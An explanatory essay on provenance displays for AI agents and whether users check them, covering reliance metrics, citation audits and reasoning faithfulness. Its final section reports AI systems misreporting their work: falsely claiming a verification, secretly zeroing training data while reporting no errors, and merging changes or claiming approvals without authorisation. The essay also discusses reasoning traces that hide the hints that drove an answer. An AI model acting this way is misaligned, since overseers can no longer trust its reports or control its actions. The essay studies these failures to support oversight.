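# Provenance displays for AI agents, and whether users check them

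## What a provenance display shows, and the argument for having one

A provenance display is any part of an AI agent's interface that shows where a result came from. It may be a link beside a sentence, a screenshot of a web page, a list of the steps the agent took, or a paragraph in which the agent describes its own work. Developers offer these displays partly as a safeguard, because agents make mistakes and a user who can see how the agent reached a result has a chance of catching them.

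The need for provenance displays grew as software took over more of the work between question and answer. A search engine returns links, and the user reads the pages. Ouyang and Narechania (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* that a chatbot writes the answer itself and selects references to support it, so trust in the answer depends more heavily on those references. An agent also visits pages, fills in forms and may spend money before the user has seen anything.

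### How an agent works

An AI agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it act. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes the process as follows: the user supplies a goal, the model turns it into a plan, and an "action layer" carries out the plan with tools, memory and outside services. The user therefore delegates decisions about how to pursue the goal as well as the work itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* divides the system into four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The harness is the software around the model that passes text to it, runs the commands it issues and can log both the text and the commands.

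A web agent works in a loop. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), a paper on checking such agents' work, represents a run as a sequence of steps, T = ⟨s₁, …, sₙ⟩, with sᵢ = (oᵢ, rᵢ, aᵢ, uᵢ). The observation o is what the agent receives, usually some representation of the current page. The reasoning r is the text the model writes about that page and what to do next. The action a is a click, a scroll or some typing, and u is the web address where it happens. After the last step, the model writes a final report for the user.

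Suppose a user asks for the cheapest refundable train fare on Friday 15 January. The agent opens a booking site (step 1) and types in the two stations (step 2). On the calendar, it clicks one square too far to the right and selects Saturday the 16th (step 3). The page reloads with Saturday's trains under a small heading that gives the date. The agent ticks the box for refundable tickets, sorts by price and reads £38 at the top of the list. It reports that Friday's cheapest refundable fare is £38, when it is actually £61.

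The example is invented, but Zhang and colleagues list failure to click the intended part of a page among the frequent faults of web agents. In their notation, the observation o₄ contains "Sat 16 Jan" while the reasoning r₄ contains something like "Friday is now selected". The agent then does everything else correctly, but for the wrong day.

A source is any page, file or tool output that the agent took information from or offers as support for a claim. A trace is the record of a run, though writers disagree about how much of the record the word covers. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, use it for whatever the interface shows the user about the agent's progress, from planned steps to screenshots. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, use it for everything recorded about a run, whether or not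 it is displayed. The difference matters because an interface may show only part of what the harness stored. An action trace is the ordered list of steps, usually with the accompanying observations.

### Where the Saturday price would show

The most familiar display is the citation, a link or reference that supports a claim. All nine chatbots that Ouyang and Narechania examined in July 2025 placed citations inside the text; six also used a sidebar and five a footer. All nine made their citations clickable, and seven showed a preview on hover. In the train case, the sentence about the £38 fare would end in a link to the booking site. If the site includes the date in its addresses, the link opens the Saturday page and the user can see the error; otherwise it opens an empty search form. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a general weakness of links, which may drop the filters and sorting that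 the agent applied. A user who then searches for Friday will find the £61 fare and catch the mistake, but only by redoing the task by hand.

A screenshot avoids that problem because it keeps the page as it was when the agent read the price. Screenshots, stored page text and tool outputs make up the observation record. The Saturday error is easiest to see there, provided the screenshot includes the date. If the agent had scrolled down before reading the price, the screenshot would show £38 and the word "refundable" but no date. The user also cannot click on Friday in a screenshot to compare.

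What an action trace shows depends largely on who wrote its lines. A raw log might read "click, element 214", which is accurate but useless to most people. A friendlier interface, such as Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI, describes each action in words. If the model writes that description as it issues the click, the line will read "Select Friday 15 January", which is what the agent was trying to do, though the user expects the line to show what it did. Any evidence that the click did something else would be in the next observation, one step further down. A real trace would also contain failed attempts, scrolling and abandoned searches, and the user would have to find the calendar click among them.

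A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer, and many products show a summary of it. In this example, the trace would most likely repeat the error. It might read "I selected Friday, filtered for refundable tickets and sorted by price", which describes a sound procedure but gives the wrong day. The model could write this without deceit because it mistook the Saturday page for Friday's. The exception is a run in which the model noticed the heading but dismissed it ("the page says Saturday, but this is probably a display fault"). The reasoning trace would then be the only place where a user could learn of the warning.

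The closing report has the same defect in a shorter form. It can also contain citations that appear to come from the harness but were written by the model. *Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of a coding agent, describes citations of terminal logs and test outputs that let users trace each step. The standing instructions that OpenAI published alongside it require the model to write those citations into its final response and make sure that the line numbers are correct. The model therefore chooses which line of the recorded log each citation points to.

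The last of these is the approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes the usual rule. Its coding agent, Claude Code, may read files in its working directory without asking, but needs approval before it modifies code or systems. Under such a rule, a fare search would trigger no prompt, because the agent only looks things up. If the user had also asked it to buy the ticket, a prompt would appear at the payment step, several steps after the mistake. A prompt that read "Buy one refundable ticket, £38?" would not show the error, but one that copied the booking site's basket, including "Sat 16 Jan", would show it just before the user paid.

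### Records, narration and explanation

In these displays, the user sees the word "Saturday" mainly in text or images that came from the booking site. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) separates information the agent itself surfaced, such as reflections and tool inputs, from information the environment returned, such as tool outputs. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction, classifying the links in a trace by how they were created. The harness emits "instrumented" links during the run, a person or a second model adds "inferred" links afterwards, and the agent reports "declared" links about itself, which Wang and colleagues rank as the weakest. In plainer terms, recorded provenance is a log that the surrounding software wrote, and narrated provenance is the model's own account.

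The two mix easily. For example, a harness can accurately log that the model wrote "Friday is now selected", but the log proves only that the model produced those words, not that the calendar changed. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a reasoning trace is model output and should not be read as an observation of the computation behind the answer. The missing property is called faithfulness, the degree to which an account matches the process that produced the result.

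Provenance also differs from explanation. Provenance is where a result came from, while an explanation is text that argues for the result, whether or not it reflects how the agent got there. The Saturday page is the true provenance of the £38 figure, but it doesn't support the claim about Friday. The agent might also write that £38 is a typical off-peak price on this line, which argues for the answer without showing where it came from. Wang and colleagues separate what influenced an outcome from what supports it, and note that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. A user who wants to check the fare needs both the page the agent read and a judgment on whether that page supports the claim.

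### The argument in four premises

The standard case for displays appears in OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper of December 2023. The more users know of an agent's actions and reasoning, it argues, the more easily they can notice that something has gone wrong and intervene, during the run or afterwards. The paper recommends a ledger of the agent's actions in particular, as a lighter method than approval prompts, because it covers more actions without slowing the agent down. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

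1. The record matches what happened.
2. The user inspects it, that is, opens the source or trace and compares it with the result.
3. Inspection lets the user tell wrong results from right ones.
4. The user acts on the finding in time.

If all four hold, fewer errors get through than would without the display.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. A summary that reads "I selected Friday" breaks the first, and it does active harm by making a diligent user more confident in a wrong fare. The second fails if the user relies only on the closing report when booking. The third fails if the user opens the screenshot, sees £38 beside "refundable" and never looks at the date. It also fails if the user is so suspicious that they reject every fare the agent finds, right or wrong, so measures of accuracy have to count good results rejected as well as bad ones accepted. The fourth depends on what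 the agent has already done. A wrong fare in a report harms nobody until someone relies on it, and if the agent has bought a refundable ticket, the user may still be able to fix the mistake. OpenAI's white paper concludes more generally that actions open to review only afterward should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

Passi and Singh arrive at a similar list from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. They complain that builders provide for intervention, with a pause button or a confirmation prompt, but neglect knowledge and observation. They also give a reason for wanting provenance even when the answer is right. An agent in the laboratory was supposed to average the movement speeds of a group of fruit flies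 but used a single fly to represent them all. By chance its figures fell within the permitted tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed them.

The display stops an error only if all four premises hold, so moderate weaknesses in each compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that each premise holds for 80 per cent of the errors for which the earlier ones held. The display then stops 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, of errors. If only one user in ten looks and the other three figures stay the same, it stops about 5 per cent.

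### The rival hypothesis

A display might also affect users who never open it. The reassurance hypothesis holds that the mere presence of links, logs and reasons raises trust, whatever they contain. Weller (2017) anticipated this in *Challenges for Transparency*, which lists eight purposes that transparency can serve. One is to let a user see why a system reached a particular decision, check that the system worked properly and challenge the decision if necessary. Another is to make the user comfortable enough to keep using the system, which benefits the company that deployed it. Users can't tell from the screen which of these purposes a display serves, and developers often want both. When Google (2025) announced its coding platform Antigravity, it offered screenshots and walkthroughs as a way to validate an agent's work and, in the same sentence, to build trust.

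Weller worried that a deployer could soothe users with an explanation that has no content. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, call such an explanation "placebic" because it is phrased as a reason but conveys no information. They modelled it on a 1970s social-psychology experiment in which a researcher asked to jump the queue at a library copying machine "because I have to make copies". A placebic citation for the £38 fare would be a link to a railway company's home page.

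In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why citations could raise users' trust. The first draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea of trust as "anti-monitoring". Someone who trusts a mechanic, for example, leaves the mechanic alone with the car. On this view, being able to check an answer raises trust even if the user never checks, and checking is a sign that trust is already low. The second reason, from social psychology, is that a citation looks like an endorsement by somebody else.

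Some of that trust might be reasonable. A company that shows its agent's sources has a motive to keep them accurate, because someone might catch its mistakes. But this works only if enough people look, and a link to a respectable booking site doesn't guarantee that the agent read the right day. Provenance displays can also shift blame onto users. Passi and Singh warn that nominal oversight turns users into "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures they had no real means of preventing. The wrong ticket, for example, looks like the user's fault because the screenshot with Saturday's date was one click away.

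The two accounts can both be partly true, but they differ on whether a display changes how many errors users catch without its help. Let c be the share of errors that users catch on their own when there is no display, for instance because £38 seems too cheap for a Friday. Let c′ be the share they catch on their own when a display is present, and p the share of the remaining errors that they catch through the display. The display reduces errors only if c′ + (1 − c′)p is greater than c. The four-premise argument rests on the unstated assumption that c′ equals c, so that any p above zero is a gain. Under the reassurance hypothesis, c′ is lower than c. Take the 5 per cent from the example above as p, and suppose that c is 30 per cent. If c′ is also 30 per cent, users with a display catch 33.5 per cent of errors in total. If seeing the links makes users less vigilant and c′ drops to 20 per cent,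 the total is 24 per cent, and more wrong fares get through than with no display.

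## How to tell whether a display helps its user

Whether a display helps its users depends on how many wrong results they accept and how many right ones they reject, with the display and without it. Researchers often substitute something easier to measure, such as trust or confidence, but either can rise while users get worse at spotting errors.

### Trust, reliance, confidence and accuracy

Trust is a user's stated belief that a system is right or dependable. Reliance is behaviour, such as booking the £38 fare. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates the two with the case of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option. The client might also trust another adviser in general but turn down one recommendation. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) argues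 that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong. If two users book every fare their agents suggest, they rely equally, but only the one whose agent picked the wrong day has overrelied. Some writers instead define overreliance by totals. Schoeffer and colleagues generally treat users as overreliant if they accept a larger share of results than the system gets right. By that definition, someone who accepts 80 of an agent's 100 results, when 80 of the 100 are right, does not overrely, even if 16 of the accepted results are wrong.

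Confidence is how sure a user is of their own decision. A user who distrusts the agent and phones the railway to check a fare may become confident about the fare without trusting the agent more. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, whether the user accepted a correct result or rejected a wrong one. A user who sees £38 beside "refundable" but misses the date will be confident in a wrong decision.

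### Appropriate reliance

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when people accept a system's output if it is right and reject it if it is wrong, but they disagree about how to measure this. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) and found three approaches. Ten studies looked only at final decisions, counting how often people accepted wrong advice or refused right advice. Ten used a newer method from Schemmer and colleagues, and two examined whether the AI's influence had improved or damaged the person's own judgment.

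Schemmer and colleagues have people decide alone, then see the AI's advice and decide again. They exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because if the final decision matches both, they can't tell which one the person relied on. They calculate two ratios from the remaining cases. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

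Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The highlights seem to have helped people take good advice without making them noticeably worse at refusing bad advice. Even so, neither group met the researchers' standard for appropriate reliance, which requires the person and the AI together to be more accurate than either alone.

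Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by outcomes. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI 99.999 per cent, an unsure person would be sensible to accept the AI's answer. Yet if that answer turned out to be wrong, the usual definition would class the decision as inappropriate. They would instead judge reliance by whether the person went with whichever of the two was more likely to be right. The objection is strong against verdicts on single decisions, but it matters much less for comparing how often people accept wrong results with and without a display, since bad luck affects both groups.

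Their other example shows that perfectly appropriate reliance does not guarantee accuracy. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes. Working alone, Avery is right 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50 per cent. The AI is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let both of them tell exactly when it is right. Each accepts the AI's right answers and classifies the other images unaided. Avery then scores 82 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake 55 per cent. The difference comes from their own skill, so a study of displays needs a comparison group of similar people doing the same tasks.

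The two-decision method also works poorly for agents. Someone who delegates a fare search has no fare of their own to revise, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out more generally that people make many real decisions without first forming an independent answer. Researchers can always count how often users accept right results and how often they accept wrong ones.

### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

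Signal detection theory offers a standard way to combine those two rates. Psychologists use it when people must tell two kinds of stimulus apart, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the formulae. Here, the hit rate H is the share of right results that users accept, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong results that they accept.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) follows the same convention but counts only cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, instead count a detected error as a hit. Switching conventions doesn't change d-prime, the measure of discrimination, but it reverses the sign of the bias measure.

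Suppose the user forms an impression of how sound each result is, represented by a number x. This number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for wrong results and on d′ (d-prime) for right ones. The two curves overlap because some wrong results look fine and some right ones look odd. The user accepts a result when x is above a threshold k.

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Thus z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. In the model above, z(H) = d′ − k and z(F) = −k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

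d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A d′ of zero means that users accept right and wrong results equally often, and a larger d′ means that they are better at telling the two apart. The criterion, −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how far the threshold is from the midpoint between the two curves. A negative criterion means that users are generally inclined to say "correct", which is called acceptance bias. If the two curves differ in width, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved, so it no longer measures only how well users tell right from wrong.

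### Two displays with the same accuracy

Suppose a hypothetical agent returns 100 results, 80 right and 20 wrong. Showing users a row of respectable-looking links makes them more willing to accept all the results. A screenshot with the date beside the price instead helps them spot the wrong ones.

| | No display | Links | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted, of 80 | 64 | 76 | 64 |
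| Wrong results accepted, of 20 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 74 | 80 | 80 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.68 |
| Criterion | −0.42 | −1.24 | 0.00 |

Both displays raise accuracy from 74 to 80 per cent, which is also what a user would score by accepting all 100 results unread. Users accept 16 wrong results with the links and 4 with the screenshot. The screenshot doubles d′, the measure of how well users distinguish right results from wrong ones. The links barely change d′ but shift the criterion, making users much more willing to accept any result.

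Accuracy rises with the links because right results outnumber wrong ones by four to one. Users gain 12 right decisions by accepting more of the 80 right results and lose 6 by accepting more of the 20 wrong ones. If a share r of results is right, accuracy equals r·H + (1 − r)(1 − F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Accepting more results of both kinds therefore raises accuracy whenever r times the rise in H exceeds (1 − r) times the rise in F. If only 40 of the 100 results had been right, the same hit and false-alarm rates would have cut accuracy from 62 to 50 per cent.

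Schoeffer and colleagues prove a version of this for users who cannot tell right results from wrong ones. If these users accept a share A of results at random, their expected accuracy is (1 − r) + (2r − 1)A, which rises with A whenever the system is right more than half the time. With r at 80 per cent, accepting nine results in ten at random gives 74 per cent accuracy, the same as for the users in the table who have no display but have some ability to tell right from wrong.

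Accuracy also weights every mistake equally. With the links, users reject 12 fewer good fares but accept 6 more wrong tickets. If booking a wrong ticket does more than twice the harm of rejecting a good fare, users are better off with no display.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation. Participants' accuracy was 61.8 per cent in the first group and 66.9 per cent in the second. The second group accepted right advice more often (77.4 per cent against 67.8) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4 per cent against 43.8). The difference in rejecting wrong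 advice is less certain, since it was not detectable across the study's four groups. Still, these figures give no sign that the fuller display helped participants tell good advice from bad.

Acceptance bias can also change with no visible effect on accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Participants given an AI recommendation needed less evidence than those working alone to say the theme was present, and those also given an explanation needed even less. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. Task knowledge predicted better discrimination but had no effect on the criterion, so it did not protect against the shift. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this bias, although it was a bias towards seeing a theme, which is not quite the same as accepting what the AI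 said.

### The net-benefit condition

So far the display has been something that every user sees. Most provenance displays need opening, so the earlier inequality for caught errors has to separate users who look from users who do not. Let q be the share of users who inspect, and a the share of errors that these users catch. Let b (the earlier c′) be the share caught by users who have the display but do not inspect it, and n (the earlier c) the share caught by users who have no display. If errors fall evenly across users, those with a display catch q·a + (1 − q)·b of them. The display therefore helps when

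q·a + (1 − q)·b > n

Suppose again that users with no display catch 30 per cent of errors, that inspection raises this to 80 per cent, and that one user in ten inspects. If the other nine stay as alert as before, the overall rate is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30, or 35 per cent. If seeing the links lowers their rate to 25 per cent, the overall rate is 30.5 per cent, barely better than with no display. At 20 per cent, the overall rate is 26 per cent, which is worse than with no display. A drop of about five and a half points among the users who don't inspect cancels the fifty-point gain for the one who does.

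The display breaks even when the share of users who inspect it, q, equals (n − b)/(a − b), provided that a is larger than b. When b is 20 per cent, that share is one user in six. A developer who cannot get that many users to inspect the display would do better to raise b, for instance by making the links less impressive.

The condition covers only caught errors, so a study has to report the hit rate too, and d′ is a convenient check on both. People also choose whether to open sources, and those who do may be the careful ones, who would have caught more errors anyway. If so, the others will have a detection rate below n even if the display has reassured nobody. Comparing people who clicked with people who did not therefore cannot measure reassurance. Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning displays at random. When the photograph and specification verdicts agreed, showing them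 cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25 per cent, although agreement had no bearing on whether the AI was right.

### Citations that nobody can open

In a thought experiment, one group of users sees the agent's fare reports as plain text. A second group sees the same reports with a small numbered citation after each fare, whether the fare is right or wrong. The citation has no preview or site name, and it cannot be opened. Since it gives no information about the fare, if the second group accepts results more or less often than the first, the citation's presence alone must be the cause.

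If people accept both right and wrong fares more often, the citations have reassured them. Acceptance might also fall, because a citation can remind readers that the claim needs support. They could even get better at telling right fares from wrong ones if that reminder made them read more carefully, even though the citation itself gave them nothing to read.

A user who clicks on a dead link learns that something is wrong, so the test works cleanly only on people who never click, or on a printed page where nobody can. But a printed page may also remove some of the reassurance. On the "anti-monitoring" view of trust that Ding and colleagues discuss, people relax because they could check if they wanted to, and readers of a printed page know that they can't. An experimenter would need both the clickable and printed versions to separate the effect of seeming able to check from the effect of a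 scholarly-looking number.

The design also needs a third group, with working citations. Using the earlier figures, suppose that users catch 30 per cent of errors with plain text, 20 per cent with dead citations and 26 per cent with working ones. The presence of citations then lowers the catch rate by ten percentage points, and the ability to open them raises it by six. Comparing only working and dead citations would show a benefit, while comparing only working citations and plain text would show harm and might lead to the wrong conclusion that checking is useless.

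### What users' own reports leave out

Asking users whether a display helps them cannot establish that it does, chiefly because they do not know which errors they have missed. Someone who has just booked the Saturday fare believes they have a cheap refundable ticket for Friday, and will rate the agent as if they did. Users could give a high trust score to the invented links as well as to the screenshot. Preference and satisfaction ratings have the same weakness, since people may like a display because it is tidy or because it spares them from checking.

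Trust ratings are also too coarse, because they usually describe the system as a whole, while catching errors requires users to trust some results less than others. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the highlighted words changed how often people adopted right advice, but average trust was almost the same, at 4.45 on a seven-point scale without the highlights and 4.40 with them. Fok and Weld's survey of earlier work describes the opposite problem, where explanations could make people more confident and make the AI seem more useful without improving decisions.

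*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and the ratings accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported lower reliance on the system, while those who used its explanations reported higher reliance. Doubters may look at evidence more, so this need not mean that evidence creates doubt. Either way, a developer who chose between displays by their trust scores might discard the one that people used for checking.

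## Whether the record matches what the agent did

Even a careful user can miss an error if the display is inaccurate. The agent that searched for train fares could produce a false record in three ways. It might cite a page as the source of the £38 fare when the page doesn't list that price. It might write that it chose a train for being the cheapest when it took the one that the site labelled "recommended". Or it might report that it compared two booking sites when it opened only one.

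An auditor can check a citation by reading the cited page, and can check an agent's report of an action by reading the harness's log. An agent's stated reason is harder to check because no log contains its actual reason. Researchers have to alter the model's input or its written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

### Checking citations claim by claim

To audit citations, researchers split an answer into statements, fetch the pages that each statement cites, and ask a person or a model whether those pages support it. In an early example, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write their own answers (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat). Human annotators counted a statement as fully supported if a reader would accept it with the words "according to the cited pages" in front.

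Liu and colleagues measured citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement. Uncited statements therefore lower recall but not precision. On average, the engines scored 51.5 per cent for recall and 74.5 per cent for precision. Precision was lower where people found the answers more useful (r = −0.96). Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some engines copied text from their sources, which makes citations accurate but often leaves the question unanswered.

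Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, examined which sources a statement cites separately from which sources support it. They drew up two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation grid, Cᵢⱼ is 1 if statement i cites source j. In the support grid, Fᵢⱼ is 1 if source j supports statement i. Citation accuracy is then

Σ CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ / Σ Cᵢⱼ

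In the worked example, an answer has seven citations, four of which point to a supporting source, so its citation accuracy is 57 per cent. The grids also show cases where the evidence is in the source list but the link goes to the wrong entry. A user who follows that link finds no support for the claim and may wrongly reject it.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested nine public products on 303 questions and reported results as of August 2025. Some were deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. In GPT-5's deep-research mode, 79.1 per cent of citations were accurate, and 12.5 per cent of relevant statements had no support in any listed source. With GPT-5's ordinary web search, only 31.4 per cent of citations were accurate, and 58.9 per cent of relevant statements had no support. A model judged whether the sources supported the statements, and its judgements correlated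 only moderately with those of human annotators (r = 0.62). Small differences between products therefore mean little, but the gap between these two modes is large.

### Why audits of the same product disagree

Three teams have recently audited Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used trending searches. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an analysis for the New York Times by Oumi, which used its own model to judge whether the cited sources supported the summaries. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used health questions.

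| | Xu and colleagues | Webb | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of overviews | March–April 2026 | Early 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | Trending searches, about half on sport | Difficult factual questions with known answers | Health questions, many of them long |
| Claims checked | 98,020 | 4,876 | 12,175 |
| Evidence | Full text of cited pages | The passages that the links point to | Text of cited pages |
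| Claims supported | 89.0% | 67% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

Of the claims that Xu and colleagues checked, 7.0 per cent did not appear in the cited pages, 2.7 per cent contradicted them, and 1.4 per cent had sources that disagreed with one another. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its source described a loop around the Moon that does not enter orbit. Human reviewers agreed with the model that judged the claims on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, but the step that split overviews into claims missed about 17 per cent of the facts in a sample, which therefore went unchecked.

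Oumi used a stricter test that looked only at the passage Google's link highlights, so a claim counted as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page. This may be closer to how real users check, since someone in a hurry is likely to read only the highlighted passage. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Google said the analysis had "serious holes". Webb reports a more specific complaint, that the questions were unlike real searches and some reference answers were wrong.

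Real searches can also be harder than the trending ones. In one health question, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice included keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Agnoli and colleagues used a judging model from Oumi that was stricter than people. In 16 of its 19 disagreements with human coders, only the coders found support. After correcting for this, they estimated that 56.7 per cent of the cited statements were supported, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 45.3 to 68.6. A further 20.8 per cent of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

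The share of unsupported claims in the same product thus ranges from about one in nine to more than four in ten, depending on the questions, the text checked and the judge. Users cannot tell which rate applies to their own question. The site's reputation also helps little, because Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claims.

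Citations do not necessarily improve as models do. Oumi compared Google's AI overviews for the same 158 questions before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 89 to 94 per cent, while the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 per cent.

The problem also appears when people, rather than models, judge the answers. Journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by public broadcasters in several countries, and found serious sourcing problems in a third of the answers.

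### Research agents and everyday chats

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. They tested whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent of citations were on topic, but only 39 to 77 per cent supported their claim. So a user who opens a link and glances at the page will usually see nothing wrong.

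The share of supported claims also fell as the agents searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked, and the pages were still on topic. The scoring may explain part of the drop, because it applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. An agent that writes longer passages could be scored lower for sentences it never meant the citation to cover.

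Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses 171,264 real conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, whereas most studies use questions that researchers chose. The researchers also ran 1,000 of the users' prompts through the companies' programming interfaces. Invented links were rare, at 1 to 2 per cent. The citation immediately after a claim supported it in 30 to 46 per cent of cases. When it did not, another citation in the same answer often did. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 per cent of claims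 matched only pages that the agent had retrieved but not cited. At least 15 to 20 per cent matched nothing that it had retrieved.

So some claims have good evidence that the user never sees, and a display can also show good evidence that the model did not use. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A citation can therefore pass every audit described above even if the claim did not come from the passage it cites.

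### Reasons that did not drive the answer

Researchers often test stated reasons with a planted hint. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, then ask again with a cue that favours a different option, such as a remark that a professor prefers C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual scoring, which counts only questions where the model moved to the hinted answer:

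faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

Chen, Benton and colleagues used planted hints to reach the result in the title of their 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (2026), which surveys this research, also describes tests in which researchers cut the model's reasoning short, reword it or insert a mistake, then let the model finish. If a mistake in a step that the answer supposedly depended on doesn't change the answer, that step probably had little to do with it.

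The results vary with the model and the task. One comparison in the survey found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason at length. But it used a single exam-style benchmark and only hints that could lead the model to agree with the user. Another study found that reasoning was often unfaithful even without a planted hint.

Researchers disagree about what the hint test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to consider an option and find a sound argument for it, and that argument might then determine the answer. The trace would be incomplete, but what it included would be true. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false account. It matters less to the train passenger, who would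 want to know that a "recommended" label influenced the choice even if the stated reasons mattered too.

These experiments also examine the model's full reasoning, while many products show users only a summary. A summary can't recover reasons missing from the full reasoning, and it can leave out others. For instance, a summary of the fare search might omit a remark about the Saturday heading as a minor detail.

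### Steps that never took place

Models also report work that they have not done. *The Agent Knew* (2026) cites a case from the system card for GPT-5.6 Preview, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model. The model marked an equation as "computed and verified" although it knew this was false. In a controlled test of another model, the agent secretly replaced part of a training run's data with zeros, reported "no operational errors", and disclosed the change only when questioned directly. Coding agents in ordinary use have merged software changes without authorisation and claimed approvals that nobody had given.

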